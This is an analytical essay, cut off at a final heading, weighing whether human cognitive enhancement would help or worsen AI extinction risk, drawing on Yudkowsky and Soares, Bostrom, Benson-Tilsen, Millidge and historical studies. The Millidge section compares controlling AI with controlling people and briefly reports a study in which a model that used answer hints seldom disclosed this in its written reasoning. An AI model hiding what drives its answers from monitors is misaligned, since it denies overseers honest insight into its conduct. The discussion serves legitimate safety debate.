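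Enhanced people would also still vary in intelligence. Suppose that building unsafe AI takes an IQ of 145 and building safe AI takes 175, a score that no test can really measure. Among a million ordinary children, normally distributed, about 1,350 would pass the first threshold and probably none would pass the second. If some method raised the average by 15 points, about 22,750 would pass the first and 32 would pass the second. The group would then include a few people able to build safe AI, but also more than 21,000 additional people able to build only unsafe AI. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 32 could outpace the others or persuade them to stop.

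A programme that chose its recruits for good character might avoid this problem. Benson-Tilsen rules that out in *HIA and X-risk part 2* because he thinks restricting access would be impractical and ethically fraught.

### People who know when they are wrong

Yudkowsky now supports enhancement. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case for smarter humans is in the book's online material, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that when people at the current level of ability believe they have a solution, their belief is only weak evidence that they do.

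They draw a comparison with alchemists, who felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Knowing how to do this ought to feel different from merely believing you know, but alchemists could not tell the two apart. Scientists still cling to pet theories until the evidence becomes overwhelming. This usually does no lasting harm because they can try again, but a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

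They contrast this with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they are rationalising, and might come to expect an idea to work only when it would.

Einstein is an awkward example because he published an incorrect version of his theory of gravity in 1913, defended it for about two years, and spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that failed. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they ask for people beyond Einstein. But nobody has observed such a person, and they are extrapolating from great insight to great self-knowledge. Halpern and Dunn report that able people favour their own side as much as others do, which is a reason to doubt that insight and self-knowledge rise together, at least within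 the ordinary range of ability.

The standard is also very high. Suppose that one proposed solution to alignment in a thousand is right, and that researchers feel sure of nine in ten of the right ones and one in ten of the wrong ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the solutions they feel sure of will be right. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would have to feel sure of only about one in ten thousand of the wrong ones, a thousandfold improvement. Checks by other people could supply part of that improvement, so it needn't all come from individual self-knowledge. This suggests that better institutions could provide some of what Yudkowsky and Soares want from better brains.

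Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to AI systems as alignment researchers for two reasons. First, an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and people would have no reliable way to check its answer. Second, humans come "pre-aligned". Moderately enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, including an ordinary concern for others, which a machine might lack. Millidge disputes this for radically enhanced people. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives.

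The plan depends on stopping AI development first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers with a flat no, and compares the attempt to building cyborg horses with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. It argues that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. There would need to be many of them, with years or decades to work, so the paper's first step is to shut down the companies building frontier AI.

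Yudkowsky's present plan depends on the kind of halt that he thought almost unattainable in 2008. He now expects everyone to die without one, so a plan with poor odds may still be the best available. But a world that could enforce a halt for decades would already have removed the immediate danger, and ordinary researchers could use the time too. Enhancement would then be one of several ways to use the halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

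In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen restates his case and explains why a pause might not be enough. He makes a pause the top priority, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out", since a ban is unlikely to last forever. Faster work on enhancement might provide that out in 40 years rather than 50, which he guesses would cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. He admits that some assumptions behind this figure are questionable, but it at least shows how small a benefit could seem worthwhile to someone who takes extinction seriously.

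### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen made his general case in November 2025, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He says he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent judgements. His shortest argument is that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, and it is not very plausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

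The argument adapts a test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In each group about 60 per cent chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the one the other group had.

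Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, a point from which a small step either way makes things worse. Most quantities have few such points, so being at one would be quite a coincidence, which the objector then has to explain.

An objector can sometimes explain why the present level of a trait is a local optimum by showing that society has adapted to it. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles all suit people of the present height. A critic of enhancement can make a similar argument about intelligence. Schools, laws and security arrangements developed around people of present ability, and some of them work only because few people are clever enough to get round them.

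Bostrom and Ord anticipate part of this reply. Schools would need new curricula and governments might want new tax codes, but these are one-time disruptions to weigh against permanent gains. In their second test, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. Yet letting it happen has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, and people who accept it have apparently already allowed for the difficulty of adjusting.

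This answer works well when the transition means revising curricula and tax codes, but less well when it could lead to extinction, which happens only once but is as permanent as any gain. People may also refuse to poison the water because poisoning is horrible, without having considered what a sudden supply of cleverer AI researchers might do. Bostrom and Ord point out that greater intelligence could reduce other threats, such as pandemics, and that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving things as they are. The test is therefore still a reason to think that somewhat more intelligence would be better in the long run. But it is little help in judging whether the world would get through the transition, which is when people would be building AI. The embryo route would at least be gradual, giving institutions about twenty years' notice of each new generation of researchers.

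The first step of Benson-Tilsen's version has another weakness. Someone who regards AI as the main threat might well say that less intelligence would reduce the risk, at least for a few decades. If average IQ fell by 15 points, the share of people above 145 would fall by about 98 per cent, and AI research would probably slow down a great deal. Dai's curve also implies that less intelligence would reduce the risk if the builders are on its rising side. A critic who accepts this isn't claiming that the present level is the best one, so the test doesn't apply to them. Benson-Tilsen could answer that a less intelligent humanity would only postpone the danger and would have less chance of ever escaping it. This seems right over centuries, but the three-step version was supposed to make such long-run arguments unnecessary.

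Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. The test is therefore strongest for small enhancements, which look dangerous on Dai's inverted U, and weakest for the gains of 30 or 50 points that Benson-Tilsen wants.

### More ideas and less need for AI

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that it takes more ideas and understanding to build an AI that is good for people than one that kills everyone. He compares this to nuclear power, where a pile that yields usable energy is much harder to make than one that melts down. Extra brainpower, he argues, should therefore help more with the good outcome.

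He adds that alignment allows only one attempt. Developers of a more powerful AI can learn from their failures and try again, but people trying to align a superintelligence can't learn from a failure that kills them, so they have to make more progress through theory alone. The history of AI since 2015 partly supports this, because computing power and experiment drove much of the progress in capabilities. If alignment depends more on theory, enhanced researchers would speed it up more than they would speed up capabilities. But good ideas speed up capabilities too, as the transformer did, and researchers also learn much about alignment by experimenting on existing systems.

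Even if he is right, enhancement might not change which machine comes first. Suppose that an unsafe superintelligence takes W units of research, a safe one takes a further E units, and researchers complete r units a year. The unsafe machine becomes possible after W/r years and the safe one E/r years later. If enhancement doubles r, a dangerous interval of 40 years shrinks to 20, but it also begins sooner. Someone still has to stop people from building the unsafe machine during that interval. The shorter interval could be valuable, since a government may find it easier to enforce a ban for 20 years than for 40. If enhancement speeds up safety work more than other research, as Benson-Tilsen expects, the interval shrinks further.

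Finally, he argues that enhancement would weaken the desire to build AI at all. People want superintelligent machines largely because they hope for cures, longer lives, cheap energy and better entertainment. Millions of human geniuses could supply these without the risk, so AI companies would find it harder to justify their work to the public. He also expects a richer and more secure society to care more about the long term and have more to spend on overseeing AI research.

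This argument is weakest on timing, because the geniuses would have to deliver this abundance before AI did, and AI already has a long lead. It is also unclear whether prosperity discourages people from building AI. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, one of the richest countries, and the same industrial growth that Benson-Tilsen credits with longer lives and more generous welfare also paid for their data centres. Companies build AI for profit and to keep ahead of their rivals, and many researchers do it because the problem fascinates them. A cure for cancer would not remove those motives. It might make voters less willing to let the companies take risks on their behalf, but this more modest effect would matter most if a ban were already in place and people were deciding whether to keep it.

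## The case that enhancement would add to the danger

People who want to wait for enhanced researchers expect the extra intelligence to go mainly into making AI safe, but their critics expect much of it to go elsewhere. The oldest form of this worry is about scientific progress in general. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give more people the means of mass killing, without making anyone less willing to use them.

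### Power and character

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) start from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them, because a life depends on many conditions and removing just one can end it. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save that many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, whereas someone who released the virus in the major airports could start a global epidemic far more quickly.

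Science spreads the power to do harm. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states became able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so with biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They don't see human character improving to match, because morality evolved in small groups whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings.

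When many people have the means to destroy the world, even a very small share who would use them is enough to create a serious risk. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy the world if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use them is about 1 in 10,000. If ten million people have the means, the chance is 63 per cent.

Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement as the remedy, which would use drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Philosophers have discussed candidates such as oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and common antidepressants. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2008 that effective methods were probably a long way off. They also wanted to make moral enhancement compulsory once it existed, which follows from their premises, since someone planning mass murder would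 be unlikely to volunteer. Even then, the treatment would have to be extremely effective. Halving the share of dangerous people in the example lowers the 63 per cent only to 39 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent would take a hundredfold reduction in that share.

Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles on the idea and found a recurring dispute over whether people could ever agree on what it should involve. This is a real problem for AI, because making people kinder would not settle their disagreements about whether to build it. An altruist who thinks superintelligence will cure most diseases has a strong motive to build it quickly, while an equally kind person who thinks it will kill everyone has a strong motive to stop them.

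The argument also fits AI imperfectly because Persson and Savulescu worry mostly about a wicked minority, while most writers on AI risk worry about well-meaning people who make a mistake. The philosopher John Harris objected that incompetence, like malice, can cause a catastrophe, and Persson and Savulescu agreed. Cognitive enhancement presumably reduces some kinds of incompetence, so it could make terrorism more dangerous but AI research less dangerous.

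### The cost of holding back

According to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Persson and Savulescu thought traditional means of improving minds might soon be enough to let a single "satanic character" end all life. Their reasoning therefore counts against schools and universities as well as enhancement by drugs or genes. In 2010 the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, found this conclusion troubling and also saw a contradiction in it. Moral enhancement by biological means would take a great deal of new science, which cognitive enhancement might supply, so it would be difficult to slow cognitive enhancement while speeding up moral enhancement.

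Fenton also disputed how Persson and Savulescu had weighed the benefits. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning a little, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton argued that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for someone with a serious disease or a farmer whose crops are failing. Refusing to enter doesn't guarantee survival either. She feared, for example, that ordinary scientists might not solve climate change in time.

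Her example now looks weaker than her general point. She thought that people would "almost certainly" fail to find a solution without enhancement, but ordinary engineers have since cut the price of solar panels by around 90 per cent. Her general point is that a world without enhancement also risks disaster, so the risks of enhancement should be compared with the risks of going without it.

Persson and Savulescu later denied that they had wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They had called faster science worse "in one respect", not overall, and they argued that it would hardly be coherent to call moral enhancement urgent while holding back research that might produce it. They asked why humanity couldn't have both kinds of enhancement, with some of the accelerated research going into the moral kind. This brings them much closer to Fenton, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about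 priorities and which kind of enhancement arrives first.

Others doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated. Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that anyone who aims at one must partly aim at the other. That may be true of enhancement in some ideal sense, but with the embryo scores now on sale, a clinic can rank embryos by predicted intelligence without knowing anything about how kind or fair the children will be.

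### Faster progress in general

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered what enhancement would mean for AI in 2013. He listed five considerations and gave a quick verdict on each:

1. Safe AI might need a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people between 130 and 170 could build unsafe AI by trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the lower range could build safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them.
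2. Safety researchers might keep the enhancement technology to themselves. He thought this would be very hard, unless the technology had some drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only devoted people would accept.
3. Powerful enhancement would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general, which could be good or bad.
4. Enhancement might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them saw the danger. He wasn't confident that either trait keeps improving above an IQ of about 140.
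5. Designers' understanding might come to matter more, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. He agreed, but expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome.

General acceleration worried Muehlhauser most. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance of building safe AI. He seems to have taken this largely from Yudkowsky, who had argued that safe AI depends on ideas that build on one another, so extra people and money can't speed it up much, whereas people working on unsafe AI can use them immediately. Muehlhauser admitted that his feelings did not yet match his opinion. He had read some economic news with glee before remembering that, on his own view, it was bad.

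Yudkowsky held this view tentatively, and not everyone in his circle shared it. Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, thought he had the effect of growth backwards. A reader of Muehlhauser's post recalled voting in the 2012 election partly on the theory that growth was bad, then deciding a year later that he had no idea whether it was.

### Less time but better minds

Nick Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He first imagined a device that speeds up everything equally. It would make no difference, because every event would still happen in the same order and with the same preparation. Enhancement matters only if it speeds up some things more than others, so Bostrom considered a case in which technology and politics change faster while people's daily lives go on at the usual pace.

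Bostrom used the term state risk for a danger that grows with the time spent exposed to it. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet faces one, and so does humanity with asteroids. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of being blown up. Moving faster reduces humanity's exposure to state risks, but Bostrom thought of a rapid leap to superintelligence as a step risk, for which the important thing is to arrive well prepared.

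Suppose, for illustration, that the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and that ten more years of preparation would cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to 15. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk and remove five. Bostrom thought the actual state risk was low enough that a delay of that length would add little risk.

Enhancement would use up the time for preparation faster, but Bostrom argued that how much this matters depends on what the preparation consists of. If a new weapon were going to give every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, countries would need time to learn to live in peace, as those of Western Europe eventually did, and smarter people might not learn it much faster. He thought controlling a superintelligence would instead take foresight and theory, and enhanced researchers could do that thinking in fewer years.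 More capable people would also be available at the critical moment. Like Benson-Tilsen later, he expected enhancement to help with control even more than with building AI, because building AI depends more on trial and error.

The contrast is less sharp now that alignment researchers can also experiment on existing models. It doesn't obviously reverse, since researchers who produced new models sooner would also make those experiments possible sooner. Laws and treaties are harder to speed up, because legislators have to hold hearings and diplomats have to negotiate, however clever the researchers are. If superintelligence arrived earlier, legislators and diplomats would have less time.

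### Which research gains most

To illustrate Bostrom's point about relative speed, suppose that an unsafe superintelligence is 20 years of research away and a method of aligning one is 30 years away. Doubling the pace of both would shorten the gap from ten years to five, but the unsafe superintelligence would still come first. To change the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than one and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful.

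A difference of that kind could arise because cleverness speeds up thinking but not the wait for computers, money or permission. In the last two rows of this table, enhancement makes people think twice as fast and leaves everything else alone:

| | Unsafe AI possible after | Alignment solved after | Dangerous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 20 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| All research twice as fast | 10 years | 15 years | 5 years |
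| Thinking is 20% of capabilities work and 80% of alignment work | 18 years | 18 years | none |
| Thinking is 80% of capabilities work and 20% of alignment work | 12 years | 27 years | 15 years |

The same cognitive enhancement can close the gap or widen it by half. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real shares.

Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons to expect it to add to the danger, in a serious attempt to doubt his own position. He thinks many of these reasons are false or misleading as he states them, but says that some give him real pause.

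He divides capabilities research into scaling, which adds computing power to proven ideas, and blue-sky work, which looks for new ones. A shortage of very difficult ideas holds back blue-sky work more than it holds back scaling, so enhancement would directly speed up blue-sky work more. Governments would also find blue-sky work hard to control. Inspectors can locate a large data centre by its chips and energy use, but they can't easily find someone with an ordinary computer and a new theory.

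Scaling depends less on brilliant ideas, but the companies doing it can attract brilliant people with money and prestige. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have kept joining the large AI companies despite loud public warnings about extinction. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same salaries. Society pays much less for alignment research, and nothing for deciding not to build something. Today's developers could also hurry if they expected enhanced people to replace or stop them.

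Alignment might also benefit less from the talent it did attract, because the work is hard to divide among many people. A hundred teams can test a new training method at once, on many network designs and data sets. In alignment, progress often means discovering why a whole class of solutions can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, a problem in computer science where researchers have proved that several broad strategies must fail. A newcomer who hasn't learned all those results will probably waste years on a doomed approach. Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment needs patience and humility, which a higher IQ may not bring.

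This seems to conflict with his earlier argument that extra brainpower should favour alignment. The two are easier to reconcile if the size of the enhancement matters, as he suggests it does. Alignment would benefit most from a few more extremely able people, whereas capabilities research would also benefit from many fairly able ones. The few IQ points that clinics now offer would mostly produce fairly able people. This is another reason for the worry behind Wei Dai's inverted U, that a little enhancement could be worse than none.

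### Rules and the people who break them

Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help AI research more than AI regulation. Restricting AI takes a lot of explaining, and voters and politicians need time to absorb an alarming idea and decide how to respond. Most of them are already alive and will never be enhanced much. They also have other concerns, and AI companies can lobby them. If researchers speed up and regulators don't, regulators may lose control quite suddenly, much as governments have struggled to stop tax evasion and film piracy.

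Enhancement could also damage the regulators more directly. Countries might quarrel over whether to allow it, which would make a treaty on AI harder to reach. Unenhanced people might feel that the future no longer belonged to them and stop trying to influence it. Enhanced people could also be hard to supervise, because ordinary people would find it harder to tell when someone enhanced was mistaken or lying. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* offers this kind of disruption as a reply to the reversal test.

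The reply is weaker if enhancement is gradual. Enhanced people could also work for regulators or invent better ways to verify a treaty, but governments would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far more.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that as long as enhancement is controversial, its users may be unusually willing to ignore other people's objections. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement might also defy a ban on AGI. Parents who chose it early might be overconfident about technology in general and raise their children to be the same. Some of those children might grow up with little loyalty to society if other people persecuted them, or become overconfident in their own judgement if other people admired them too much.

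Nobody has tested this, and the effect would probably weaken as enhancement became ordinary. But that would help little if the earliest users had the most influence. The first enhanced people could also form a close community with shared blind spots, and society might trust them too much because they were obviously clever.

Many of these mechanisms rest on a simpler fear that enhancement would make people more capable but no wiser. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also acquired an adult's self-control. One reader of the essay argued that the problem already exists, because almost none of the millions of people with very high IQs are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is suggestive, but it assumes that the risk is as large as the reader thinks. Some of those people may have considered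 the matter and disagreed, and others may prefer a different career.

### Aligning the enhanced

Beren Millidge's November 2025 objection would apply even if enhanced people never worked on AI. He imagines a society spending about as much on producing them as is now spent on data centres. At a very rough $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children annually, more than twice the number of births in the United States. Such a society would soon depend on its enhanced members for most of its ideas and much of its wealth. Everyone else would need those people to have good intentions, which is the alignment problem with humans in place of machines.

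He thinks the human version is harder. People already have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, and clever psychopaths can hide their intentions for years. Engineers, on the other hand, have ways of controlling an AI system that nobody has with a person:

- They can record its internal activity without its knowledge, and read the reasoning it writes out.
- They choose most of what it learns from.
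- They can pause it, restore an earlier version, or run many copies under different conditions.
- They can retrain it, or alter particular parts of the network, when it behaves badly.
- Once they have one well-behaved system, they can copy it exactly, whereas every enhanced child would be different.

Millidge argues that genetic selection for good character would not make up for this. Researchers would have to know how thousands of variants affect personality in people far outside the range anyone has studied, and each experiment would take about twenty years. He also asks what anyone could decently do if 10 per cent of a generation turned out to be brilliant psychopaths plotting to take over. A company can delete a bad model, but the options with people are prison or worse. Better brain science might eventually let researchers read and correct human minds, but by then they would probably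 know enough to build AI directly from it.

The comparison is good on control, but it slightly overstates the machines' advantage. Developers can record everything inside a network and still not understand it, and a model's written reasoning can be misleading. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and found that one model, when it used a hint, mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Exact copying also has a drawback, because every copy shares any hidden flaw in the original. Ten million different people are unlikely to all want the same terrible thing, and some of them would probably report the others.

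Millidge also gives little weight to where each process starts. Most parents raise reasonably decent adults without being able to read their children's thoughts or restore them to an earlier version. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they argue that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives. Millidge replies that human values are not stored in the brain in any special way, and that people learn them largely through language and culture, the same material language models learn from. This shows that a model can learn what people value, but not that it will be motivated by those values. Millidge could fairly respond that psychopaths also learn what people value without being motivated by it.

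The two sides are partly describing different people. Millidge has in mind IQs of around 300, far beyond anyone who has ever lived, while Yudkowsky and Soares want people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann. Their claim about motives is much more believable for the smaller change. But ordinary motives are not always reassuring in someone so able. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

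The gradual approach that Yudkowsky and Soares favour would let others see how each step turned out. Millidge also concedes that the first enhanced children would give society ten to twenty years' warning before they had much influence. This would help reveal gross problems such as cruelty or mental illness. It would be less useful against his worry that power corrupts people over time, because the children wouldn't yet have had any power.

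## The view that it hardly matters who gets there first

Some people think it matters very little who builds transformative AI, while those who want enhanced researchers and those who fear them both think it matters a great deal. The first group argues that a discovery comes when its ingredients are available, so if one person misses it, somebody else soon finds it. They also argue that competition among companies and countries then decides what people build with the discovery, so a kind builder and a ruthless one end up making much the same thing. If both claims are true of transformative AI, it would make almost no difference if an enhanced researcher built it first.

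### Simultaneous discovery

In February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office within a few hours of each other. Such coincidences are common. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* also mentions Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

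Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases of parallel discovery. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the two Columbia sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for such discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable given railways and electric motors. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor once its preconditions are in place.

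The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently. On his view, singletons, which only one person ever makes, are the discoveries that need a special explanation. Many apparent singletons are really multiples, because researchers drop a project when they see a rival's result in print. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished, which other scientists later rediscovered without knowing of his work.

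Merton still believed in genius. He found that other scientists had also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it had taken about 30 of them to do it. On this account, a genius does alone what many less gifted people would eventually have done between them. That is a reasonable picture of what an enhanced researcher might be, and it implies that such a person would mainly make discoveries happen sooner.

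The lists of multiples also fit a less deterministic story. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands by pure chance, in proportions close to Merton's:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples, if people choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
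| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 1 |

More than a third of the apples are still on the tree after everyone has picked, so a long list of multiples is compatible with a lot of luck in what people find in any one period. People can reach again, so the remaining apples get picked later.

### Whether, when and in what form

An individual might affect whether an advance happens, when it happens, or what form it takes. Simultaneous discovery is fairly good evidence that individuals seldom affect whether a discovery happens, at least when many people are looking for it. It also suggests that they often change when it happens by only a few years or less.

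The qualification about many people looking is important. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are focused on the problem. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, when hardly anyone was working on the problem in his way. Their rediscovery was inevitable in a sense, but it took 34 years, until three botanists found them again in 1900.

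Thousands of well-funded capabilities researchers are looking for the same things, while far fewer people work on alignment. An exceptional person who finds a better training method has probably found it months before someone else would have, but one who finds a missing idea in alignment might be ahead by much longer. This supports the case for enhanced researchers, provided they choose to work on alignment.

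Lists of multiples provide very little evidence about the form an invention takes, because their compilers had to ignore differences in form to count two inventions as one. Ogburn and Thomas listed five inventors of the steamboat. One of them, the Marquis de Jouffroy, ran a boat briefly on a French river in 1783. Another, Robert Fulton, began a regular passenger service on the Hudson in 1807. Counting both as "the steamboat" ignores the 24 years between them and most of what made Fulton's boat useful.

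Nuclear power is a clearer example. Physicists in several countries could have built reactors by the 1950s, using ordinary water, heavy water, gas or liquid metal as the coolant. The American admiral Hyman Rickover chose ordinary water for most of his submarines. Companies with experience of that design then sold it to power stations, and it now dominates the industry. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that it may not have been the best choice. Nuclear power would have arrived without Rickover, but it might have relied on a different reactor design.

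### Competition as a filter

A determinist can reply that competition settles the form too. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism for this, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies try many technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some bring wealth or military power, and societies that reject them tend to lose wars and markets, or copy the winners. Over time, the arrangements that compete well survive, whether or not anybody likes them. Japan's rulers, for example, had restricted contact with the West for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. By the end of the century, Japan had railways, factories and a conscript army.

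The same thing could happen to AI companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said at a summit in 2026 that even companies led by well-meaning people have to do what their rivals do or disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). If that is right, replacing a careless founder with a wise one achieves little, because the wise founder would face the same choice.

Selection takes time, though. Suppose there are ten laboratories of equal size. Nine are careful and grow by 50 per cent a year, and one is careless and doubles every year. The careless laboratory won't be larger than the other nine combined until the eighth year. After three years it will have only about a fifth of the total, so if transformative AI arrives then, a careful laboratory could easily build it first. Dafoe himself thought that determinism works better for broad trends than for small-scale events, and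 who builds one machine in one decade is a fairly small-scale question.

Fear of competition can change a company's behavior before competition itself does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports several complaints about Anthropic from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that its current safety policy drops earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned businesses. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive. If a company can afford such decisions and stay at the frontier, competition seems to limit its choices but not fully determine them.

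Competition also selects only for traits that affect success. If two models are equally capable and cost the same, competition won't determine which moral views they express, but their developers' preferences might.

### What happens when a leader dies

It is hard to measure how much individuals matter, because leaders don't come and go at random. Voters remove presidents during recessions, for example, so a recovery under the next president may have nothing to do with the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of those deaths is close to random. They found 57 such leaders with usable economic data between 1945 and 2000.

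For each death they compared the country's average growth over the years just before with its average over the years just after. Growth always fluctuates, so they then asked whether the changes were larger than usual. Their measure was

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

where σ² is the normal variance of that country's yearly growth and T is the number of years in each period. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. It was significantly higher. The results imply that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer after a decade.

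Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths affected growth in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to contest the leader's rule, but found no effect on growth in democracies. The deaths also changed monetary policy. They had no detectable effect on wars, but wars are rare enough that the study could have missed a real effect.

A laboratory whose founder has firm control may be more like an autocracy, and one with a strong board or regulator more like a democracy. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board could not constrain him much, though the staff perhaps could. The comparison with governments is only suggestive, since a company facing fierce competition has less freedom than a dictator with a captive population.

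In Jones and Olken's model, the effect of a change of leader is proportional to θ√(1 − ρ), where θ is how strongly a leader's quality affects growth and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. If ρ is 0.9, the effect is only about a third of what it would be if ρ were 0. A leader with great power can therefore still be replaceable, if the successor would use that power in the same way. Similarly, an enhanced researcher would need to have a large influence on transformative AI, and to use it differently from the person likely to have it otherwise, for it to matter which of them got there first.

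Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution to economic growth and found few whose effect they could distinguish from chance. Leaders may matter in general, but even with decades of data it is difficult to tell which ones were good. Parents or institutions hoping to pick the right builder of AI would have to choose in advance.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues have used deaths in a similar way to study science. In 2010 they looked at 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly, and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. A larger study in 2019 covered the fields of 452 such scientists. After the star's death, former collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew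 on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

These stars had apparently shaped their fields partly by discouraging outsiders. Progress continued after they died, as Merton would expect, but their deaths changed its direction and who was responsible for it. The 2019 study therefore supports the idea that individuals affect how a field advances more than whether it does. It also suggests that a dominant genius can hold a field back, which is a risk to consider in proposals to create more geniuses.

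However, life science is a loose guide to AI. University biologists depend on grants and journals that a few senior people can influence, whereas an AI researcher with an unpopular idea may be able to take it to a rival company. Both sets of studies also looked at people who had already risen to the top, so they can't show how a field would have developed if those people had never entered it.

### How closely laboratories follow one another

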